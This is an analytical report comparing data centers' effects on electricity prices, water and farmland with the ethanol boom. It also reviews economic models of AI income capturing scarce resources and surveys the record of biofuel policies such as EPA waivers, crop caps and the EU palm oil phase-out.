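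Farmers can plant more corn the following spring, but power companies have been slow to add capacity. According to PJM, its auction for 2026/27 attracted almost 2,700 megawatts from new and expanded plants, while forecast peak demand rose by more than 5,400 megawatts. The next two auctions attracted only 774 and 525 megawatts of additions, even though prices were at the cap.

The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJMs Capacity Market* (2026) attributes investors' reluctance to uncertainty about data-center demand and about PJM's rules, which PJM repeatedly considers changing. The blending mandate gave distillery builders a firmer guarantee. The price cap may also discourage investment. According to PJM, owners of 810 megawatts of capacity asked for more than the cap in the 2027/28 auction and sold nothing.

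A shortage of electricity also affects people differently from a shortage of grain. When grain is scarce, prices rise until some people eat less or farmers feed fewer animals. Households in PJM's region keep using power but pay more for it, and everyone faces a higher risk of blackouts. PJM says that missing its target doesn't necessarily mean it will fail to meet demand. *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM had planned to buy emergency supplies in the fall of 2026 but postponed the purchase after federal regulators approved only part of its plan.

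### Why studies of earlier household rates show less

The most important reason is that the retail study ends in 2024, before the first very high capacity price took effect in June 2025. All the capacity in the auction for 2024/25 cost $2.2 billion, about a third of the amount the monitor now attributes to data centers alone.

Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up 54% from the year before, according to Utility Dive. Capacity costs rose 262% and account for about a third of the increase, although the new capacity price applied for only seven months. Electricity itself accounts for more than half. Data centers probably caused only a small part of that, since Kay and colleagues find an effect of just over 10% even in the region with the most data centers.

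Kay and colleagues estimate only how data centers change the cost of generating power. A study of retail prices also captures how data centers change the cost of wires and, at many utilities, how long-term contracts and utility-owned plants protect customers.

Most of the results for the years up to 2025 are compatible. If energy is half of the retail price, a wholesale increase of 2% to 6% would raise retail rates by 1% to 3% before any saving on wires. The utility studies mostly find increases of 1% or 2%. Only the 6% fall that Watten and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with the dispatch model, because it would require very large savings on wires.

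PJM's customers will pay high capacity prices until May 2029 because of auctions already held, so later studies of retail electricity prices should find larger increases if they compare PJM with other grids. Comparisons within PJM will still miss most of the effect, because the latest auction set the same price across the region.

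## Measured water and land use by data centers

Data centers' water and land use is recorded much less thoroughly than electricity prices, which grid operators publish for every hour. The federal government has never systematically assessed how much water data centers use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), and no one tracks how many acres they occupy. Most figures come from company reports, utility records and rough calculations.

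### Ways of counting water

Water withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a river, aquifer or public supply. Water consumption is the part that doesn't return to the source, usually because it evaporates. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) warn in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* that many published figures for "water use" could mean either.

Data centers consume an unusually large share of the water they withdraw, because many evaporate it for cooling. Among 36 large data centers with data on both withdrawal and consumption, the median consumed 74% of the water it withdrew. Customers of American public water systems consume about 12% on average, because most of the water they use goes down a drain and returns to a river after treatment.

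Data centers also use water indirectly, because the coal, gas and nuclear plants that supply their electricity need it for cooling. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies in which this indirect consumption is 2.4 to 12 times the consumption on site. The Congressional Research Service cites an IEA estimate of 1.5 times. Power plants mostly use untreated water, so this consumption doesn't take up capacity in a town's water system, though it can matter in a dry river basin.

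A water utility has to build pumps, pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand. Many data centers use most of their water on a limited number of hot days, so even a data center that uses a modest amount over the year can require a lot of new equipment.

### National totals and company figures

American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, up from 5.6 billion in 2014. Medalie, Galanter and colleagues (2025), in *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20*, estimate that irrigation, public water systems and power plants withdrew an average of about 223.6 billion gallons of fresh water a day. Data centers' on-site use in 2023 was about 47 million gallons a day, equal to about 0.02% of that amount.

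The Congressional Research Service also repeats an estimate that data centers' direct use is about 2% of the water the country consumes. This is far too high. For 17 billion gallons to be 2% of the total, Americans would have to consume only about 1% of the fresh water they withdraw, and irrigation alone consumes much more than that. Figures in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) imply that data centers account for about 1% of the water that customers of public systems consume, so the estimate may come from confusing the two totals.

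The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) cites an estimate that generating electricity for data centers consumed 211 billion gallons of water in 2023, which works out to about 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives about 0.47 gallons per kilowatt-hour for coal, gas and nuclear plants. At that rate, the total would be about 83 billion gallons. The estimates may differ because some studies count evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams.

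A much larger figure circulated in September. Amir (2026), in *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, puts the water use of data centers in those states at 10.4 million acre-feet, or about 3.4 trillion gallons. Even if every American data center were in those seven states, this would be about 18 gallons per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. That is roughly twice what the country's power plants withdraw on average to generate a kilowatt-hour, and far more than they consume. The figure may include all the water that power plants in those states use, including water used to generate electricity for other customers.

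In 2024, the American data centers of five big technology companies together withdrew about 10.8 billion gallons of water and consumed 8.3 billion, according to figures Han and colleagues compiled. One company accounted for 72% of the withdrawals but 35% of the electricity used for computing. It consumed 1.13 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of computing, more than 11 times the lowest rate among the five.

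Seven colocation firms, which rent out space for computers, consumed another 2.5 billion gallons. The five technology companies account for about 86% of the computing load in their part of the industry, and the seven colocation firms for about 22% in theirs. Scaling up each group gives about 21 billion gallons for the country, which is reasonably close to the 17 billion for 2023 given how fast the industry is growing. But over two-fifths of the 21 billion is an estimate for other colocation firms, which assumes they use water at the same rate as these seven.

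Koomey's *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* found that seven of the world's 20 largest operators don't publish a figure for water use per kilowatt-hour. Among those that do, Amazon and Meta had the lowest rates. The ranking is only rough, because some companies report water withdrawal while others report consumption, and because Amazon's cloud business funded the study.

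Cooley and Shimabuku found that 65 large data centers worldwide withdrew a median of 121,000 gallons of water a day, 6.7 times the average for a large American office building. This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because some of the 65 could be campuses with several buildings. Withdrawals ranged from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day, and the top three data centers accounted for about a third of the total. Industry groups say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building, which could be true even if the large ones that AI firms build use more.

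Irrigating corn for ethanol takes much more water than data centers use. Andy Masley, a blogger who defends data centers against many environmental criticisms, estimates that it takes 1 to 1.5 trillion gallons a year, roughly 40 times data centers' projected on-site consumption in 2028. His ratio compares water withdrawn for irrigation with water consumed by data centers, and it leaves out the water used by the power plants that supply them. Adding the 211 billion gallons used to generate their electricity brings the ratio down to about 4 to 7, based on data centers' total for 2023. Neither ratio shows whether a town has enough treated water for a data center.

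### The hottest day of the year

Han and colleagues estimate that a data center uses 3 to 10 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, and sometimes more. For a hospital, the ratio is typically less than three. One data center in Wisconsin requested 700,000 gallons a day of capacity, although it expects to average only about 23,000, because it needs water for cooling for at most 480 hours a year. Its annual total of about 8 million gallons would irrigate roughly 40 acres of corn with 8 inches of water, but the local utility has to be ready to supply 30 times the data center's daily average on a single day.

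A 100-megawatt data center with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak capacity of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons of water a day, which many towns don't have to spare. In the latest federal survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people averaged 0.84 million gallons a day of unused treatment capacity.

Han and colleagues project that if data centers keep using water at 2024 rates, they will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030. New York City's supply averages about 1,000 million gallons a day. If data centers cut their water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% every year, the range falls to 227–604 million. The highest cost estimate for the new capacity is $58 billion, about a third more than the $44 billion cost of building one 1-gigawatt data center. AI firms could afford this much more easily than the towns that host their data centers.

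Air cooling avoids most of this water use, but technology companies report that water-cooled data centers can use 25–35% less power than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Air cooling therefore increases electricity demand on hot afternoons, when power is already expensive. A town that refuses a data center's request for water may slightly raise electricity prices across its region.

### How water shortages affect other users

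Public water systems generally charge what it costs to provide the service, so the price of water, unlike that of grain, doesn't automatically rise in a shortage. According to the Congressional Research Service, these systems supply about 97% of the water data centers use, and some charge large customers less per gallon. Companies therefore have little financial reason to avoid dry places. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new data-center construction since 2022 has been in areas with high water stress.

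Officials and utilities ration scarce water through permits and connections. In many states, a utility has to serve customers in its area if it has enough capacity and water rights. Otherwise, the utility may turn a data center away, make it wait or require it to pay for new equipment. In 2022 the water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, said it would consider more data centers only if they greatly reduced their peak use.

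In Newton County, Georgia, a data center requested about 6 million gallons of water a day, which could have used up the county's surplus. Han and colleagues report that the existing system couldn't supply it. They also cite a projection that water rates there will rise by 33% over two years unless the county finds outside money for upgrades, compared with about 2% in a typical year. The upgrades would also serve other industry and future growth, so data centers may not be responsible for the whole increase.

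A project to supply an Indiana development district with another 25 million gallons of water a day will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion, including wastewater treatment. A data center in the district is due to receive 8 million gallons a day, or 32% of the new supply. Because it has to wait for this water, it may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031. The state is paying part of the cost, partly with money from taxpayers who will never use the water.

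Money can't always solve the problem quickly, because finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years. A county in Virginia expects to expand supply for a data center from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day. The county acknowledges in its records that this will limit the water available to nearby communities and hold back their development. The water authority now has to look for new sources decades earlier than planned.

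Evidence from outside the United States is more limited. Thames Water, the largest water utility in the United Kingdom, has reportedly discussed "restricting or reducing or objecting to" data centers' water use during the hottest periods. IFPRI reports that data centers are replacing farmland near Mumbai and Bengaluru, which has raised concerns about water depletion. Neither report shows that other users lost water.

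In the American cases, data centers affect other users mainly by raising their expected bills and leaving less water for future growth. Smaller effects would be hard to detect because utilities usually combine data centers' use with everyone else's in their reports, some supply agreements limit what the parties can disclose, and operators rarely publish their use on the hottest day. Public records are therefore too incomplete to show how often households have paid for capacity that a data center needed.

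### Data-center land and ethanol land

Masley estimates that American data centers will occupy about 1,400 square miles by 2028, although his calculation is for 2030. Most of that area is open land around the buildings. He adds up to 1,000 square miles for power plants and concludes that the total is at most 5% of the 30 million acres that farmers use to grow corn for ethanol. The table compares this estimate with narrower and broader ones.

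| Land included | Square miles | Share of ethanol corn land |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings only | 25 | 0.05% |
| Whole data-center sites | 1,400 | 3% |
| Sites and power plants, Masley's upper estimate | 2,400 | 5% |
| Sites, plus solar panels for all their power (450 TWh a year) | 3,900–6,400 | 8–14% |
| Sites, plus solar panels for all their power (649 TWh a year) | 5,000–8,600 | 11–18% |

The true share could therefore be higher than 5%. The first solar row uses Masley's figures for a reliable round-the-clock supply, and the second scales them up to Smith and colleagues' projection of electricity use in 2030. Companies are unlikely to rely on solar alone, and gas plants need very little land. The comparison also ignores distillers grains. If a third of ethanol's land counts as growing animal feed, each share in the table rises by half, so 5% becomes about 8%.

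Masley's estimate of 1,400 square miles is uncertain. He starts with about 300,000 acres today and assumes that each new gigawatt needs 1,500 to 3,000 acres. With the 45 gigawatts of growth he expects, the total would be at most 435,000 acres, or 680 square miles, less than half his estimate. But the Water Foundation counts nearly 3,000 data centers in development, and the average site that developers bought in 2024 was 224 acres. If all of them opened on sites of that size, data centers would occupy a total of about 1,500 square miles. Even then, the sites alone would take up about 3% as much land as ethanol corn.

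*The US Data Center Boom Is Feeding on the Nation's Agricultural Crisis* (Graddy-Lovelace et al., 2026) reports that over a third of data centers planned or under construction displace farmland. Nearly one in five of those operating in late 2026 are on land that someone farmed or ranched in 2008. These results come from satellite images and forthcoming research, so other researchers can't yet check how the team classified each site. Satellite maps also caused disputes about ethanol, because idle cropland can look like grassland. Data centers are much easier to recognize, but the same difficulty could affect estimates of what was there before.

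Both findings can be true because Graddy-Lovelace counts sites and Masley counts acres. If a third of the 3,000 data centers in development each took 224 acres of farmland, they would use about 224,000 acres. That is 0.7% of the land used to grow corn for ethanol and 0.03% of the country's 876 million acres of farmland. Graddy-Lovelace and colleagues put the loss at tens of thousands of acres, but the article they cite for this covers only three states.

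The loss can be much larger for a particular town. According to Masley, planned data centers would take up 14% of Archbald, Pennsylvania. Data centers can also bring in a lot of money. In Loudoun County, Virginia, they occupy 3% of the land and provide 38% of the county's general fund revenue.

More farming communities will face this choice as companies build in rural areas. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis that found 87% of existing data centers in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones in rural areas. The Texas Tribune (2026) applies the two-thirds figure to all data centers, as if the shift had already happened. It also reports at least 248 planned data centers in Texas. At the average site size, these would cover about 56,000 acres, an area equal to 0.04% of the state's farmland.

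An acre of farmland used for a data center is harder to return to food production than an acre used for ethanol corn. In *Balancing Data Center Growth with American Agriculture*, an American Farm Bureau article, Higgins and Nelson point out that converting farmland to other uses is generally permanent. A farmer who grows corn for ethanol can sell the next crop for food or feed. However, demand for ethanol also led farmers to plow grassland, and the carbon lost from that land can take decades to build up again.

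### Farmland prices and rents

Developers can pay far more for land than farmers can. A column in the trade magazine Farm Equipment reports a price of $70,000 an acre for farmland at Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Masley cites an offer of $60,000 an acre in Pennsylvania. *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs*, from the farm advocacy group Farm Action, argues that sellers then start pricing nearby farmland at what a developer might pay, which shuts out new farmers. Masley replies that higher land prices make existing landowners richer.

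Both arguments are plausible, but they concern different people. Tenants, who farm about half of American cropland, gain nothing when land values rise, and they may lose their fields if the landlord sells. Owners who keep farming may owe more property tax, although Indiana and some other states tax farmland based on what it can produce, not its sale price.

Data centers probably affect farmland rents less than ethanol did. Ethanol raised crop prices, so farmers could afford to pay more rent for every acre of corn land. A data center can raise the sale price of a neighboring field, because another developer might buy it, but the corn grown there is worth no more than before, so the rent may stay about the same. This argument doesn't come from any of these sources, and it may not hold where data centers take so much land that farmers have to compete for what is left.

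Individual offers are weak evidence of data centers' general effect on farmland, because the highest offers attract the most attention. Masley describes a study of 2023 home sales in three northern Virginia counties, which found higher prices closer to data centers. According to the study, this may be because data centers and expensive homes cluster around the same infrastructure. A convincing study of farmland would compare sales and leases near proposed sites with those in similar places, before and after companies announced their plans.

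## Growth models: could AI outbid people for scarce resources?

A data center today competes for electricity with people who mostly earn their living by working. If AI systems came to do most of the world's work, their owners would have much more to spend and workers might have much less. Some economists and AI researchers argue that many people could then struggle to afford land, energy or food, even in a far richer world. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

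1. AI systems and their owners come to earn most income.
2. Producers can't quickly expand the supply of some resources, such as land and energy.
3. Buyers with more to spend obtain more of these resources.
4. Necessities can therefore become dearer for everyone else, even while total output grows.

The short-run price formulas for grain and electricity took people's incomes as given. Here incomes change too.

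### A worked example with a fixed energy supply

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of energy a year and can't produce more. Everyone spends 10% of their income on energy. Most people together earn $90 billion of the economy's $100 billion, so they get 90 units, and the owners of AI get the other 10.

AI then takes over much of the work. Total income grows tenfold to $1,000 billion, but most people's share of it falls from 90% to 30%, or $300 billion. Most people now spend $30 billion on energy and AI's owners spend $70 billion, so most people get 30 units. They pay over three times as much as before for a third of the energy. However much the economy grows, their share of the energy falls by as much as their share of income.

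This doesn't necessarily make them poorer overall. They have $300 billion, and if other prices haven't changed, everything they used to buy would now cost $171 billion, including $90 billion for energy. They could afford their old purchases as long as total income had grown at least about fourfold.

The result is worse if the scarce resource takes up more of people's spending. If everyone spends more than a third of their income on it, buying 90% of the supply costs more than 30% of all income, which is more than most people together have. No amount of growth would then let them buy as much of it as they used to. The argument is most worrying for the poorest, who spend the largest share of their income on food, although only part of that spending pays for land and energy.

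The outcome also depends on what AI's owners buy. If they spent only 2% of their income on energy, most people would still get 68% of the energy. The owners' share of spending might be that low if they used energy only at home, since someone with a hundred times the average income doesn't heat a hundred times as many rooms. But a data center can turn almost any amount of electricity into computing, so AI's owners could spend a larger share of their income on energy than other people do.

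### Why workers could lose most of their share of income

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, model machines that are perfect substitutes for workers. Adding one machine lowers wages slightly, and capital owners gain exactly what existing workers lose. In the long run investors also build more factories and tools, which can bring wages back to their old level. Workers' share of total income still shrinks toward zero, because machines do a growing part of the work. By comparison, labor has received around 60% of American economic output for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025).

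Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage at something, meaning a task at which they are least far behind the machines, so both sides gain from trade. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, accepts this but points out that horses still have a comparative advantage, even though the combustion engine greatly reduced their economic value. Comparative advantage means that people can find work, but it doesn't determine what the work pays.

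### What a fixed resource does to wages

Korinek distinguishes resources that producers can make more of, such as computer chips, from those they can't, such as land. Energy and raw materials are somewhere in between. An advanced Nvidia chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make it, but Korinek expects the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years. Housing, energy and food may therefore become more expensive relative to computers and to human labor.

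In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, adding a resource in fixed supply removes the recovery in wages. As machines multiply, they and people compete for the same land, real wages fall and landowners receive the gains. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* derives this from a standard formula for economic output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in all work.) With made-up exponents, the formula is:

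output = technology × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

AI workers count as labor. If labor and capital both double while land stays fixed, output rises by only 87%, so output per worker and the wage both fall by 7%. A 7% improvement in technology would offset that fall, so if land matters this little, ordinary progress could easily keep wages rising.

However, land rents rise by 87% in the same calculation, so a wage rents half as much land. Better technology doesn't help, because in the formula it raises wages and land rents by the same percentage. People could earn more and still afford less space. Epoch AI doesn't make this calculation, but the result suggests that falling wages are a poor test of whether AI is outbidding people for land. Technology would help if it let people live and eat well on less land, for example through taller buildings or higher crop yields.

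The Epoch AI article gives a 1 in 3 chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are guesses informed by the formula rather than calculated from it. They also concern only wages, and people could live on dividends or government payments instead.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that a fixed resource can hold wages down even if some tasks always require people. In their model, AI takes over increasingly complex tasks, and investors build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. If enough of that work remains, wages can rise forever. But if production also needs a fixed resource, such as minerals, each additional machine eventually earns too little to be worth building. Automation still continues until people and machines compete for the same tasks. In a simulation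 where the resource earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years, labor is no longer scarce and earns the same return as capital.

That simulation leaves out other technological progress. When Korinek and Suh remove the fixed resource and let AI do research, output and wages eventually grow without limit. They expect both scarcity and faster research to matter but don't combine them in one model, so their results can't show whether faster research would outweigh scarcity, or for how long.

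### From lower wages to unaffordable necessities

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AI systems that act for themselves and own what they earn. They compare the result to the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until scarce resources stop it. AI systems could multiply much faster than people, because computing keeps getting cheaper while a person needs about as much food and space as ever. At first this does people little harm, since AI mainly needs things like silicon, and people gain from trading with it. Later the AI systems compete for land and energy until people with ordinary incomes can't afford either. The human population could then fall even without starvation, because people might have fewer children if they can't afford the space and education they want for them.

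The scarcity argument holds even if AI owns nothing, because a small group of human owners would have the same effect on energy prices if they spent their income on more computing. Human ownership makes it easier to share the income, though, because governments can tax people and companies under existing law.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live well but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI outcompetes them for land, energy and raw materials, and they can't afford necessities, even though total output is growing and entertainment could stay cheap. Companies might also stop supplying some goods that people need, because people account for so little of total spending. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. In the worked example, people who lose two-thirds of their income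 share can still buy what they used to unless growth is modest or the scarce resource takes up a large part of their spending.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that in a vastly larger economy even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) replies that a tiny share would buy very little if food stayed scarce and its price kept rising. Either could be right, because Bostrom's conclusion holds for goods that producers can make more of but not for goods that depend heavily on a resource in fixed supply.

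### When cheaper AI lowers the price of scarce resources

Cheaper AI doesn't always make land and other scarce resources more expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply and everything else. In this model, the total rent on the fixed good rises only if the economy devotes fewer resources to the automated good.

For example, suppose an economy has $100 of resources besides its land. It uses $40 to make AI services and $60 to make other goods. People always spend as much on land as on those other goods, so land rents are also $60. Then the cost of making AI services halves. If people buy the same amount of AI services as before, the services take $20 of resources, which leaves $80 for other goods, and land rents rise to $80. If people buy twice as much, rents stay at $60. If they buy three times as much, the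 services take $60, which leaves $40 for other goods, and rents fall to $40.

This is a useful correction to the idea that automation must drive up rents. But in Song's main model, making the automated good uses none of the fixed good, whereas data centers use land and a lot of electricity. If people responded to cheaper AI by using three times as much of it, data centers could need more electricity, and the price of electricity might rise where Song's model predicts a fall. The model therefore fits land for housing better than it fits energy.

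Song also finds that the income from owning computers can shrink almost to nothing if better technology keeps getting more out of a fixed stock of chips. The income lasts if computing capacity continues to limit how much AI people can use. Most of the income could therefore later go to the owners of land or energy rather than to the chip companies and data center owners who profit today.

### More energy, taxes and shared ownership

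Energy supply can grow, which weakens the second premise. In the worked example, supply would have to triple for most people to keep their original 90 units with 30% of income. Tripling takes about 37 years at 3% annual growth and less than 12 years at 10%. The outcome depends on whether supply grows faster than workers' share of income falls.

Energy use is far from its physical limits. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, though the true figure is closer to 0.01%. Korinek adds that AI could help develop nuclear fusion. Pueyo notes that waste heat from much higher energy use would eventually warm the planet, but for the next few decades, waits for power plants and grid connections are a more serious constraint. The supply of land is harder to expand than the supply of energy.

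Governments could also tax the owners of scarce resources. Taxing land itself doesn't reduce the amount of land, so Korinek and Stiglitz argue that such a tax could compensate everyone who loses from AI without discouraging production. In the worked example, the energy owners receive $100 billion a year. If the energy costs nothing to produce, all of this is rent, and the government could tax it away and pay it to most people. With that money alone, they could buy the entire supply at the going price. They would probably spend much of it on other things, but they could afford at least as much energy as before.

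In reality, energy costs money to produce, and a heavy tax on new power plants would discourage companies from building them. In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore distinguish rents from the normal return that investors need to build. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a high profit may be a reward for taking a risk.

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on what people consume to replace much of the revenue from taxes on wages. But consumption taxes would raise little money if AI systems used most of the economy's output for their own purposes, because there would be little human consumption left to tax. Governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%. A lower rate would leave people with too little now, and a higher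 one would slow growth too much.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that gets its revenue from AI profits depends less on its citizens' work, so it has less reason to do what they want. The taxes could still work, but this is a good reason to create them while workers still have bargaining power.

People may also own shares in AI, directly or through a pension or public investment fund. If most people in the worked example owned half the assets that earn the other $700 billion, their income would be $650 billion and they would get 65% of the energy. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell what they own, because people are less patient than AI systems or because AI systems can offer more. They suggest limiting land sales and giving people permanent rights to some energy, or an income that rises with land and energy prices.

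Pueyo doubts that shareholders would keep receiving anything, because companies that pay no dividends can reinvest more and outgrow those that do. This assumes that owners no longer control their companies and that governments don't step in. As long as shareholders can still replace a board that never pays them, shared ownership protects people better than Pueyo suggests.

### Biofuels as a precedent

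Pueyo responds to the argument that a tiny share of income would be enough by pointing to "the role of biofuels in recent famines". Most of the evidence shows harm less severe than famine, but the precedent is relevant. Rich people can eat only so much, which limits how far they can bid up the price of grain. Ethanol let motorists use much more of it, unintentionally drawing grain away from poorer buyers. AI could similarly give rich buyers a use for far more electricity than they need at home.

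Biofuels can't show whether AI will come to earn most income, because distilleries bought corn but didn't replace the work people earned their living from. High crop prices can even raise farm workers' wages, but that might not happen if machines also did the farm work.

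## The policy record on biofuels: what worked

A biofuel policy worked if it reduced pressure on food or land, did so at a reasonable cost, and lasted. Few of the measures governments have tried since 2005 meet all three conditions. Most limits on crop-based fuel kept its use from growing but did not reduce it, and rules about which crops counted often shifted demand elsewhere.

### The waiver requests of 2008 and 2012

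The EPA can waive the RFS for a year if carrying it out "would severely harm the economy or environment" of a state, a region or the country. The agency refused Texas's April 2008 request to halve the requirement, and it refused again when the governors of ten states asked for a waiver during the 2012 drought.

The EPA (2008) read the law strictly, requiring a "generally high degree of confidence" that the mandate itself would cause severe harm. Texas objected that a significant contribution should be enough, because no single cause ever explains what happens to a state's economy. The EPA answered that Congress had written "cause or contribute" in other parts of the Clean Air Act but not in this one.

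On this reading, the decision depended on how much a waiver would lower the price of corn, regardless of how much damage the drought had done. The EPA estimated this with a model from Iowa State University. The model draws random values for harvests, fuel prices and other uncertain factors, then calculates how much ethanol the market would use with and without the mandate. If the market would use more than the law requires anyway, a waiver would not change the price of corn. The table combines the 2008 results with those in the EPA's *Notice of Decision Regarding Requests for a Waiver* (2012).

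| | 2008 request | 2012 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected corn price with the mandate (per bushel) | $6.00 | $8.02 |
| Chance that the mandate was forcing extra ethanol use | 24% | 11% |
| Average fall in the corn price from a waiver | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Average fall if the mandate was forcing extra use | $0.30 | $0.58 |
| Fall in the worst case | $1.38 | $1.86 |
| Average household's yearly saving on food | $4.01 | $2.59 |

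Other economists expected more from a waiver. In a 2008 Texas A&M University model, the mandate had a 42% chance of forcing extra ethanol use with a normal harvest and an 88% chance with a harvest 10% smaller. The consultant Thomas Elam estimated that a waiver would cut the corn price by $1.05. The EPA reasonably doubted his result, because ethanol output in his model fell by 2.1 billion gallons even though producers were already making more than the law required.

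The agency also got its forecast for 2008 wrong. It assumed that oil would average $125 a barrel, but by December oil cost less than $40, and the mandate seems to have briefly forced some purchases then. Corn was also much cheaper by that time, so livestock farmers needed a waiver less than in the summer.

A waiver was less valuable in 2012 because the law already let fuel suppliers that used more biofuel than required save the extra compliance credits for the following year. The EPA assumed corn ethanol would have to cover 13.6 billion gallons of the requirement over the crop year and that suppliers had 2 billion gallons of saved credits, so they needed only 11.6 billion gallons of new ethanol. It expected them to use more than that for commercial reasons. In Babcock's model, the saved credits lowered the corn price by $1.91 a bushel, and a full waiver would have lowered it by only another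 $0.58. The credits cost the government nothing and required no emergency decision. But they are available only if suppliers used more ethanol than required in earlier years, which adds to demand for corn in those years.

Refiners also had little reason to stop using ethanol for just one year. Most were making a low-octane gasoline that needs ethanol to meet fuel standards, and they had built separate tanks and transport for it. Switching to another octane source would have been expensive, especially if they had to switch back a year later. A study by the Energy Policy Research Foundation, which the EPA reviewed, found that a long waiver could free over 18 million acres for other crops, while one lasting six months to a year would do almost nothing.

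*The EPA vs. State Economies*, from the free-market think tank CEI, argues that the EPA made the burden of proof "virtually impossible to meet". That seems fair. In the cases where the 2012 model found that the mandate forced extra ethanol use, a waiver would have saved livestock farmers almost $4 billion, or 5% of their feed costs, and the agency still didn't consider the harm severe. It also declined to examine whether the mandate might push individual farms out of business. But a looser test would probably have achieved little in either year. By 2008 the distilleries already existed, and a one-year waiver could not undo whatever encouragement the promise of a mandate had given to building them.

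Waiving the biodiesel requirement could even have hurt livestock farmers. Processors crush soybeans into oil and a protein meal that animals eat. With less demand for the oil, they would crush fewer beans and make less meal. Babcock estimated that the price of soybeans would fall by 3.5% but the price of meal would rise by 4.2%.

### Ceilings on fuel from food crops

The 15-billion-gallon ceiling on corn ethanol ruled out a much more damaging policy and cost the government nothing. Without it, companies could have used corn for all 36 billion gallons planned for 2022. That would have taken over 12 billion bushels, about as much as the 2010 harvest.

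The ceiling probably explains little of the plateau in corn ethanol since 2010, though, because the 10% limit on ethanol in ordinary gasoline took effect first. In its rule for 2026 and 2027, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), EPA expects conventional biofuel, mostly corn ethanol, to fall short of 15 billion gallons in both years. It kept the total requirement high, so fuel suppliers have to make up the difference with other biofuels, such as diesel made from soybean oil. A ceiling on one crop can therefore increase demand for another if the total requirement stays the same.

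The European Union's cap on biofuels covers all food crops. In 2012 the European Commission proposed that fuel from these crops should count for at most 5% of transport energy, roughly what Europeans already used. After three years of negotiation, governments and the European Parliament settled on 7%. A 2018 directive tightened the cap by limiting each country to one percentage point above its 2020 share, up to a maximum of 7%. The cap has lasted more than ten years and removed much of the reason to expand production, although investors who had built for the original 10% target lost part of their expected market. Because the cap was higher than actual use, it didn't return any land to food production.

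### China's halt to new grain distilleries

China acted earlier and more directly. At the end of 2006, as grain prices rose, its government stopped approving new corn-ethanol plants and told companies to use crops such as cassava and sweet sorghum instead, though the few existing grain plants kept running. This prevented an American-style boom in the country with the world's second-largest corn harvest. Blocking plants before construction was also much cheaper than closing them later would have been.

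The halt lasted only as long as grain was scarce. By 2017 the Chinese government held more than 200 million tons of corn, some of it going bad, and it announced that all gasoline would contain 10% ethanol by 2020. It suspended that plan once the stocks had shrunk. Officials could change course because they controlled the stocks and the permits. The policy also moved some demand abroad, since Chinese distillers imported cassava from Southeast Asia, where it is also a food crop.

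### Europe's phase-out of palm oil

Under the 2018 directive, EU countries have until 2030 to stop counting crop fuels with a high risk of indirect land-use change toward their renewable energy targets. A crop falls into this category if more than 10% of its expansion since 2008 has been onto carbon-rich land, such as forest and peat. In 2019 the Commission put the figure at 45% for palm oil and 8% for soybeans, so the phase-out applied only to palm oil.

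EU palm oil imports have since fallen. Biofuels International's *EU palm oil imports declined further* (2026) puts them at about 2.85 million metric tons in the 2025/26 marketing year, just over 5% less than the year before. The German oilseed growers' association UFOP attributes the decline to changes in EU law. But the decline doesn't show that companies cleared less forest, because other buyers can take the oil. Indonesia, the largest producer, raised the share of palm-based fuel in its diesel from 35% to 40% in 2025. It allocated 15.6 billion liters of palm-based fuel for the year, which requires roughly 14 million tons of palm oil, almost five times what the EU imports for all purposes.

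Indonesia and Malaysia also challenged the phase-out at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that it discriminated against palm oil in favor of European rapeseed and American soybeans. WTO panels ruled on Malaysia's case in 2024 and Indonesia's in 2025. They accepted that the EU could restrict fuels because of indirect land-use change, but faulted how it applied the rules, including its failure to keep the data up to date.

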